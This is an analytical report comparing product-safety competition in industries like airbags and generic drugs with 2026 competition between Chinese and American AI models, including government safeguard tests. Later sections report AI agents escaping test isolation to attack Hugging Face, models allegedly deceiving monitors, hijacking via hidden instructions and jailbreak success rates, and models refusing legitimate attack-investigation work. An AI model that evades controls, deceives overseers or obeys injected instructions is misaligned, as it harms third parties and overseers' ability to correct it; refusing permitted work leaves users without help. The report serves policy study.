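Inui and colleagues inferred quality from prices and sales, so their measure has the same limitation as Amiti and Khandelwal's. Some refusals were for misleading labels rather than dangerous contents. Export quantities were already higher in the year before a refusal, which suggests some of the surviving firms were growing anyway.

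The eight cases show further limits to Vogel's argument. A strict market can raise exporters' standards only where it has rules, and American regulators had none for how airbag inflators should age. It also has to enforce its rules, which the United States barely did for small parcels. If the market depends on the exporter, as it did for some generic drugs, the regulator may make exceptions. A carmaker may also equip the same model differently outside Europe, so European buyers' demand for high safety ratings may not protect people elsewhere.

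A strict market's pull on foreign firms works best where a firm badly needs approval and the regulator inspects the product itself. COMAC wants European certification for its C919 partly because airlines elsewhere value it. Non-Western markets can have this pull too. China's rule on car door handles may change the cars that foreign companies sell worldwide.

### Injuries in American factories

Factory injuries are another way to test whether price pressure makes firms cut spending on things customers cannot see. Someone who buys a metal bracket cannot tell whether the worker who made it was hurt. American factories also report injuries to the government, so researchers have far more data on them than on hidden product defects.

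Injury risk rose by 13% at the smallest plants in industries that competed with Chinese imports, according to *The effects of import competition on worker health* (McManus and Schaur, 2016), a study of American manufacturing from 1996 to 2007. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, McManus and Schaur used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

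In a 2014 version of the study, McManus and Schaur explained why a struggling plant might take more risks. Many of the costs of an injury, such as higher insurance premiums, come later, and a plant that closes first never pays them. Suppose working faster saves $8,000 this year but causes an injury that will cost the plant $10,000 next year. A plant that is sure to survive would lose $2,000 by speeding up. A plant with a 30% chance of closing before then expects to pay only $7,000, so it would gain $1,000 on average.

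The 2014 version estimated that growth in Chinese imports caused about one extra injury or illness a year for every 100 workers at plants with fewer than 50 employees. At plants with 1,000 or more, the increase was 0.04. Small plants tend to be less productive and are more likely to close, so the pattern resembles Amiti and Khandelwal's finding that competition discourages firms far behind the frontier.

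Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) also found in *Import penetration and workplace safety* that Chinese imports made American factories more dangerous. They point to lower spending on safety and to anxious workers who followed safety procedures less carefully. The effect was weaker where unions were strong, perhaps because unions can object to dangers that customers never see. It was also weaker at firms with distinctive products, which fits Shapiro's argument that a healthy profit margin protects hidden quality.

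Lai, Lu and Ng (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*. They found that industries facing more import competition had lower injury rates and a smaller share of dangerous jobs. In a 2019 draft, they credited import competition with about 12% of the improvement in manufacturing safety. They also noted that injury rates at American tyre factories rose, relative to similar industries, after a 2009 tariff sharply reduced imports of Chinese tyres.

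Both accounts could be partly right. McManus and Schaur measured changes at plants that stayed open, while Lai and colleagues emphasise that the most dangerous jobs disappeared. Small surviving plants might have become more dangerous even as the average American factory job became safer. But the two teams used the same government injury data and similar methods, so their different focus may not fully explain why they disagree. If the dangerous jobs moved to China, many of the injuries probably happened there instead.

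None of these studies measured whether the factories' products became less safe. A plant that neglects its workers' safety might still protect its customers, who can buy elsewhere. But the two studies that found more injuries support the idea that a firm struggling to survive will spend less on preventing harms it doesn't expect to pay for.

### Doubts about the comparison

The eight cases are not a random sample. Takata's inflators and contaminated heparin became famous because people died, and anyone looking for well-documented cases will find more disasters than uneventful years. Suppose importers introduce 1,000 cheap parts, and buyers cannot judge the quality of 900 of them. Ten of those 900 cause disasters. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find that buyers could not judge the quality in every case, but 890 of the 900 parts, or about 99%, caused no disaster. The conditions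 may therefore show where disasters can happen, but not how often they do.

It is also easy to choose conditions that fit when the outcomes are already known. Studies that did not select products for having failed partly guard against this. The WHO's surveys of HIV medicines and Noh et al.'s comparison of generics are both of this kind, and both agree with the pattern in the table.

A more serious problem is that much of the good news concerns reliability. Memory chips, televisions and Japanese cars provide the best evidence that foreign competition made incumbents improve, but the figures are for breakdowns and repairs, not injuries. Products can be more reliable without being safer, as was probably the case with the small Japanese cars of 1980.

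Without those reliability figures, the evidence is much thinner. Chinese carmakers improved their own crash-test results, and Indian companies maintained the quality of their HIV medicines. Independent pharmacies in Hyderabad protected the quality of their antibiotics, but their new competitor was also Indian. None of the eight cases clearly shows that a cheaper foreign entrant made incumbents' products less likely to injure people.

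Some improvement would have happened even without foreign competition, because technology keeps advancing. Amiti and Khandelwal allowed for this by comparing the same product across countries in the same year, which removes the effect of any progress that reached every country equally. Memory chips allow a similar comparison. American suppliers' failure rates fell sharply during 1980 while Japanese suppliers' rates barely changed, although general progress in chip making should have helped both.

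Technical progress could explain more of the improvement in cars. In Consumer Reports' surveys, problems per 100 new Japanese cars fell from 34 in 1980 to 11 in 2000, while the American figure fell from 105 to 23. If the American figure had fallen by the same proportion as the Japanese one, it would have reached 34. Progress common to both countries could therefore account for 71 points of the 82-point American improvement, and catching up for only 11. This may understate the effect of competition, because the Japanese firms were also improving partly to stay ahead of their rivals. But it may also overstate the effect, because a carmaker with many faults can start by fixing the easiest ones.

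## Low-priced Chinese AI models and the response of American developers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open-weight AI model, which anyone could download, run and alter. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), have since released open-weight models. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on their own computers and charge for access.

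Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were Chinese in August 2026. But users still spent more on American models, and Chinese models led in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China questioned companies including Airbnb and DoorDash about Chinese models. The committees found that American businesses were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

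### How much cheaper Chinese models are

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use.

The Chinese price advantage can disappear when models are compared at similar performance. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

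DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, reversed that result. CAISI (2026) compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Whether DeepSeek's V4 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends on the mix of tokens a task uses. Per million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input, 1.45 cents for input it had already stored, and $3.48 for output. OpenAI charged 75 cents, 7.5 cents and $4.50. A task with 100,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output would cost 24.4 cents with V4 Pro and 16.5 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If the task instead reread a million stored tokens and produced the same amount of output, it would cost 8.4 cents with V4 Pro and still 16.5 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

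Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes the average cost per task in its general test of ability. The July figures below come from its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The September figures come from a later, harder version of the test, so they are not comparable with July's.

| Month in 2026 | Chinese model (score) | Cost per task | American model (score) | Cost per task |
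|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GLM-5.2 (51) | $0.32 | GPT-5.6 Luna (51) | $0.21 |
| July | Kimi K3 (57) | $0.94 | Claude Opus 4.8 (56) | $1.80 |
| September | GLM-5.3-Flash (42) | $0.25 | GPT-5.6 Terra (42) | $1.40 |

The Chinese model was 82% cheaper in the September comparison but about 50% more expensive in the first July comparison. The price gap also depends on which American model is chosen. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 10% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points higher than Kimi K3.

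The programmer Simon Willison noted that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 2.8 cents a task in the summer, roughly a tenth as much as several other Chinese models that performed no better. But by November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models had the lowest cost at most levels of ability. Chinese models are often much cheaper than well-known American ones, but an American buyer can sometimes save more by choosing a different American model.

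The low prices may not last. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are losing large sums with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If so, these companies avoided part of the cost of developing their models.

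### Government tests of safeguards

Safeguards make an AI model refuse dangerous requests or resist manipulation. They are a largely hidden part of a model's quality, because a company can easily see whether the model writes good software but cannot easily see how it will respond to a skilled attacker.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test covered agents, AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a message it reads. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents that used leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious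 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The next Chinese model whose safeguards CAISI examined did better. This was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When an automated system kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

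GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI gave it tasks that involved building attack software and didn't state a malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones.

GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models come from different companies, so these results do not show that Chinese developers in general improved within a year. CAISI tested the American models as their developers sell them, with extra filters, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded files. Z.ai's paid service might have blocked more requests. The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, but less fair for a business choosing between two services.

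Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mainly measures how well the model can attack computers rather than how often it refuses to. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this test. The assessment's only finding about Kimi K3's safeguards is that they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

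In September CAISI called Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then tested GLM-5.3's safeguards on Anthropic's behalf (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of Anthropic's own model, Claude. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security research firm, separately found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

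Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and CAISI has a stake in these results too. Its duties include securing American leadership in AI, and when it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates". Such findings can be correct and still be easy for buyers to dismiss, as Autoliv's warnings about Takata were. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which makes simple bias less likely. The British institute provides an outside check on the models' ability, but it has published much less on how Chinese safeguards compare.

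All these tests leave the safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. The House committees estimate that doing so for GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The institutions' customers did not choose that model, so this was third-party harm. The reports do not show whether the attacker could have done the same with an American model.

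### Testing inside China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, has run safety tests of AI models since 2024. It works with an industry association to persuade companies to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the latest round, in which companies could register products for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. The tests cover coding models, agents and AI smartphones, among other things. CAICT does not appear to have published the 2026 results yet.

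In July 2025 CAICT rated the safety of 15 models for writing software: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It put one in its safest category, "controllable risk", and rated three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. But CAICT published most of its results without naming the models. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese model produced harmful content three times as often under attacks designed to elicit it.

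Developers can use anonymous test results to fix their models, but customers cannot tell from them which models to avoid. Euro NCAP could reward Chinese carmakers for safer cars because it named each car model it tested. CAICT's certificates could similarly reward developers of safer AI models if large buyers required them, as aid agencies required medicines to be on the WHO's list, but there is no sign yet that buyers do.

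Chinese and American testers also mean partly different things by safety. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on "sensitive" categories, which they treated as a content risk. Chinese content rules cover political speech, so a model can do better on such a test by censoring more. CAISI, by contrast, counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

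Chinese law does not require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at a Beijing university, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that regulation of the most advanced models depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reporting to the government.

### Whether Chinese developers are doing more

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day. The companies may have tested other models privately. The count covers only Chinese firms, so it can't show how far behind American firms they are.

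Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese AI developers have begun to do more about safety. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of severe risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its newest model closed.

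Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

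The delay achieved little if Anthropic's later tests are right. Moonshot's and Alibaba's measures may protect outsiders better, because users cannot easily restore an ability the developer has removed or download a model the developer has kept closed.

Competition is only one possible reason for these steps. Thorbecke instead points to debates abroad about the dangers of AI and to pressure from Beijing, which has announced plans for AI legislation and added loss of control to its official concerns. There is also little evidence from before the autumn that competition was raising standards. The table shows overall grades from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

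| Developer | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− |
| xAI | United States | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F |

None of the three Chinese developers improved, and two did worse. But the reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the steps that Thorbecke describes. They graded policies and publications as well as models, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean a more dangerous product.

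Public ratings of individual models could give developers a stronger commercial reason to make them safer. On 3 December 2026 Arena, an American company that ranks AI models, published its first safety ranking of agents. It took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and tested each one five times on 15 open-weight models in a sealed computer system. The models complied in about 15% of attempts on average, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

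The American model Inkling 2 Small did best, complying 3.6% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second at 8.4%, but another Chinese model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied 44.2% of the time. As with generic drugs, the country of origin is a poor guide to the individual product. Arena has not yet tested closed models by this method, so the ranking does not show how Kimi compares with Claude or GPT.

Artificial Analysis launched a similar index two days earlier. The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Without the harmless requests, a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything. Both rankings are only days old, so it is too soon to know whether buyers will use them.

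### Price cuts by American developers

Some American companies have responded to Chinese competition by cutting prices or cancelling planned increases. Liu reports that OpenAI decided in the summer of 2026 to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, while Anthropic abandoned a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5. Z.ai then charged $4.40 for a million output tokens from GLM-5.2, compared with $10 for Sonnet 5.

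Chinese competition was probably not the only reason prices fell. Artificial Analysis found that models nearly as capable as the best had become two to three times cheaper within eight days in July, and three of the four companies whose launches it described were American. Better chips and software also make models cheaper to run.

American developers made their deepest price cuts on smaller models, where customers could switch to a Chinese one, but they did not cut prices across the board. OpenAI launched its new top model, GPT-6 Astra, in September at 2.5 times the per-token price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Intel made a somewhat similar move when it left memory chips to Japanese firms and earned its profits from microprocessors.

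This pattern suggests that price pressure is most likely to weaken safeguards on cheap models. Suppose a developer spends 2 cents a task on filters and monitoring. That is 0.6% of the $3.26 that a task cost with GPT-6 Astra in September, but 11% of the 18 cents it cost with Luna. In Shapiro's analysis, a thin margin also leaves the seller with less to lose if customers find out that monitoring was weakened. Nobody appears to have published evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has saved money this way.

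### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

The leading American developers have written safety frameworks, which set out what protection a model needs before they train or release it. Several of these frameworks have allowed a company to provide less protection if its competitors do.

OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because the protections would otherwise do society little good.

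Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a clause similar to OpenAI's. The company went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models until it had adequate protections. It argued that stopping on its own while less careful competitors continued would achieve little. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay mainly if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

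The reasoning is sound for one company but can fail when a whole industry follows it. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards creates a 10% chance of a serious attack in a year, and each additional developer that drops its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each developer's contribution is small, but if five drop their safeguards, the chance rises to 15%.

These clauses apply to any competitor, including an American one, so the changes are not clear evidence of a response to China. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, blamed a "more extreme" race in capabilities, according to the institute, but did not single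 out Chinese companies. Weaker commitments also don't mean that current models have weaker safeguards, and American models still had the strongest safeguards in CAISI's tests.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading AI developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, presents the Chinese reply.

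Analysts quoted there said the Americans wanted to protect their market share. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposal an attempt to turn a short lead into lasting barriers for other firms. He also said it suited Anthropic's plans to go public, which Reuters had reported the day before the essay appeared. A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition".

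The critics could find some support in Amodei's essay. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, and he supported continued limits on chip exports to China and stronger measures against copying American models. Both policies would hurt Anthropic's competitors, whether or not they improved safety. Some Americans were suspicious too, including David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who said the companies were trying to shape regulation in their own interest.

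Compulsory audits could also favour large companies. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. If an audit cost $10 million a year, it would take almost a tenth of Z.ai's revenue, but only 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brought in $10 billion.

Global Times has its own interest in defending Chinese companies, and a commercial motive does not make a safety warning false. The newspaper also treats the launch of GPT-6 Astra as proof that OpenAI was not slowing down, but OpenAI launched the model before Amodei's essay. The release of GPT-6.2 two months after the essay is more relevant, though new releases alone do not show whether progress has slowed.

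American developers could have shown their sincerity by slowing down alone, but a six-month pause could have used up most or all of their lead over Chinese developers. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. Amodei therefore wanted the United States and other countries to bring China under similar limits. This would require the agreement of the Chinese government, which had just called such arguments fear-mongering.

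## What the industrial cases imply for AI competition

An AI agent that deletes its owner's files or obeys instructions hidden in an email harms the company that uses it. That company can switch to another model, as Hewlett-Packard could switch chip suppliers, so developers have a commercial reason to make agents reliable and hard to hijack. But a hospital has no say in which model a criminal uses to break into its computers. The same is true of most victims of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody stops it in time. Competition gives developers much less reason to prevent these harms to third parties.

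In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents were being tested on their hacking ability when they got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and they gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face was not using the agents, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a safer product.

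### The six conditions applied to AI

The entries below are judgements about the position in December 2026.

| Condition | Harm to the buyer | Harm to others | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible before harm | Increasingly | Partly | Chinese cars in Europe |
| Gatekeeper could exclude | Yes, if the buyer is large | In some countries | Hoverboards in 2015 |
| Quick, traceable failure | Usually | Often quick, hard to trace | Generics in America |
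| Maker loses money | Yes | Rarely | Battery devices |
| Entrant wants a reputation | Yes | Yes, but with little effect | Japanese cars in America |
| Incumbents could improve | Yes | Only their own models | Memory chips, Takata's inflators |

Buyers can see for themselves whether an agent finishes its work, and testers can measure how well it resists hijacking and publish the results, much as Euro NCAP does for crash protection. Misuse is harder to test for, because somebody may find a new way past a model's safeguards the day after the test. Loss of control is even harder to test for, and today's tests may leave out the conditions that would cause it, as Takata's heat tests did when they ran for hundreds of hours without the moisture that caused the damage.

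Large companies can screen AI models for themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese models. That may protect DoorDash's secrets, but it doesn't protect people outside the company, which usually requires government action. China and the European Union have legal powers to exclude a model, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The American position on AI is roughly similar to its position on hoverboards in late 2015, before they had a safety standard.

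An unreliable agent usually fails soon after a company starts using it, and its records show what it did. Attacks can be quick too, but the victim may see only a hacker and never learn which model helped. If the hacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no record either. Even developers can be slow to notice what their own agents do. According to *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, in the law and security journal Just Security, Anthropic's models also escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Both Anthropic and OpenAI took days or weeks to discover their breaches.

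Developers lose sales when their agents serve buyers badly, but harm to other people has cost them little money so far. A company that gives away a model's weights loses no sales when a criminal downloads them. If the company has no office or assets in the victim's country, it may be as hard to sue as an anonymous battery seller in Shenzhen.

Some customers have a reason to prefer weaker safeguards. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first tried two of Anthropic's models. In an explanation quoted by Brookings, a Washington research institute, Hugging Face said the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. It then used a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

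Suppose a filter wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 200, and each refusal wastes 50 cents of the customer's time. The filter costs the customer a quarter of a cent per request. If it also prevents one attack in every 100 million requests, and each attack would do $1 million of harm to outsiders, it saves outsiders an average of one cent per request. Society gains from the filter, but the customer would rather buy a model without it. Takata's inflators, by contrast, endangered the people who bought the cars, so a well-informed buyer would have wanted the safer part.

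Large Chinese developers sell under their own names and want business customers abroad, so in this respect they are more like Toyota than like the battery sellers. They also gain from wide use. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the USCC, counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models and argues that adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. But programmers mostly judge a model by its ability and price. Derivatives also make it less clear whose reputation is at stake. For example, the American company Nvidia had compressed the version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used.

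American developers have the money and knowledge to improve, and their models had the strongest safeguards in government tests. On reliability, these developers resemble the best American chip makers of 1980. On misuse, they are in a worse position than Autoliv, because each inflator Autoliv sold protected the person in front of it, while safeguards on an American model protect nobody from an attacker who uses a different model.

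### Where the comparison breaks down

Carmakers took years to replace Takata's inflators, but nobody can recall an open-weight model at all, because the developer doesn't know who has copies and can't switch them off. A closed model is easier to withdraw than any physical product. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). However, Fortune reports a warning that customers who see American models disappear at short notice may turn to Chinese ones.

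Copies of an open-weight model also cross borders without passing through customs. The newsletter OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* contrasts these models with Chinese electric cars, which earlier kinds of trade barriers could keep out. Officials can stop cars at a port, but a single copy of a model on a foreign website can supply a whole country.

Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a test of the original may be a poor guide to how an attacker's version will behave. A driver who disconnects an airbag mostly endangers the people in that car, but someone who removes a model's safeguards can endanger strangers and share the altered version. For open-weight models, it is more useful to test how much harm the model could do once its safeguards are removed.

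The danger also depends on the software around the model. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who says much of the risk comes from the "harness", the software that lets a model run code or open files. The danger from a memory chip also depended on the product it went into, but the chip's maker usually knew roughly what its customers were building.

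An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had written it deliberately, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge people, but an AI model can learn such behaviour in training without anybody intending it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for a car's steel frame, which cannot respond differently because it is being tested.

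Finally, governments treat AI as a source of power as well as a product. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". A government that fears falling behind may tolerate risks from its own AI developers that it would not accept from a toymaker. It also has reason to doubt a rival government's assurances that a model is safe.

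### What the law can already do

The European Union has the broadest safety law for these models. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training material. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

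The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the law firm WSGR, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small developers therefore risk a larger share of their turnover. The maximum is €600 million, or 3%, for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15%, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

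The Commission prefers to start with informal talks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission's role is closer to that of a product safety agency than an aviation regulator. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models, because withdrawing one stops official downloads but leaves existing copies in use.

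Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a developer must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the country's content rules, according to Just Security. These checks mainly control what a model tells Chinese users, and do not cover harm to foreigners. But Tech Policy Press reports that China has not approved any American models and is moving towards requiring its own most capable models to stay closed. If China imposes that requirement, it will do more to stop dangerous models from spreading than any American import rule could.

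The United States has no comparable law. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the authorities access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

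American purchasing rules are stricter. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the Pentagon may not use AI systems from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Pentagon contractors may not use them either, though the defence secretary can grant waivers, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

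Congress may go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a bill that would extend the ban to the whole federal government and cover software built on Chinese models. A Senate proposal for the next defence act names ten Chinese companies and covers models derived from theirs. Neither had become law by mid-October. Unlike the WHO's list of medicines, these rules exclude products by nationality, so a Chinese developer cannot become eligible by improving its safeguards, while an American developer with poor safeguards stays eligible.

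Liability is the remaining check, and California is testing it. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He argues that the company's practices are a "public nuisance" because they endanger the public, and that its promises about safety are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Xinhua adds that OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during tests, but had disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

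Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each of the two defendants for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. Unless the court counts violations broadly, the ordered changes and the loss of profits may therefore matter more than the penalties.

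The suit can reach OpenAI because the company is based in San Francisco. A similar suit against a Chinese developer that only publishes weights might end in a judgment that the plaintiffs could not collect. Liability that only some developers face also raises their costs, which could push customers towards models from developers who don't face it.

The new European directive on compensation treats software as a product, but it exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also compensates individuals rather than businesses, so a hospital could not claim under it if a hacker destroyed its records.

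### Four policies compared

Published ratings need no new law, and Euro NCAP's experience suggests they can work where buyers care about the result. Ranking agents by how well they resist hijacking would give developers a reason to improve something customers currently can't see. Testers would have to keep changing the attacks, since developers could train a model to pass a fixed set. Rating models on misuse carries a risk that crash-test ratings don't, because criminals could use the results to find and download the model that most readily helps with dangerous requests.

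Requiring certification before sale would do more to protect outsiders. Just Security proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, should pass tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control before it can enter the American market. Regulators could later withdraw certification if they found a new fault. The WHO's list and aircraft certification show that a cheaper foreign producer will meet a strict standard to enter a valuable market.

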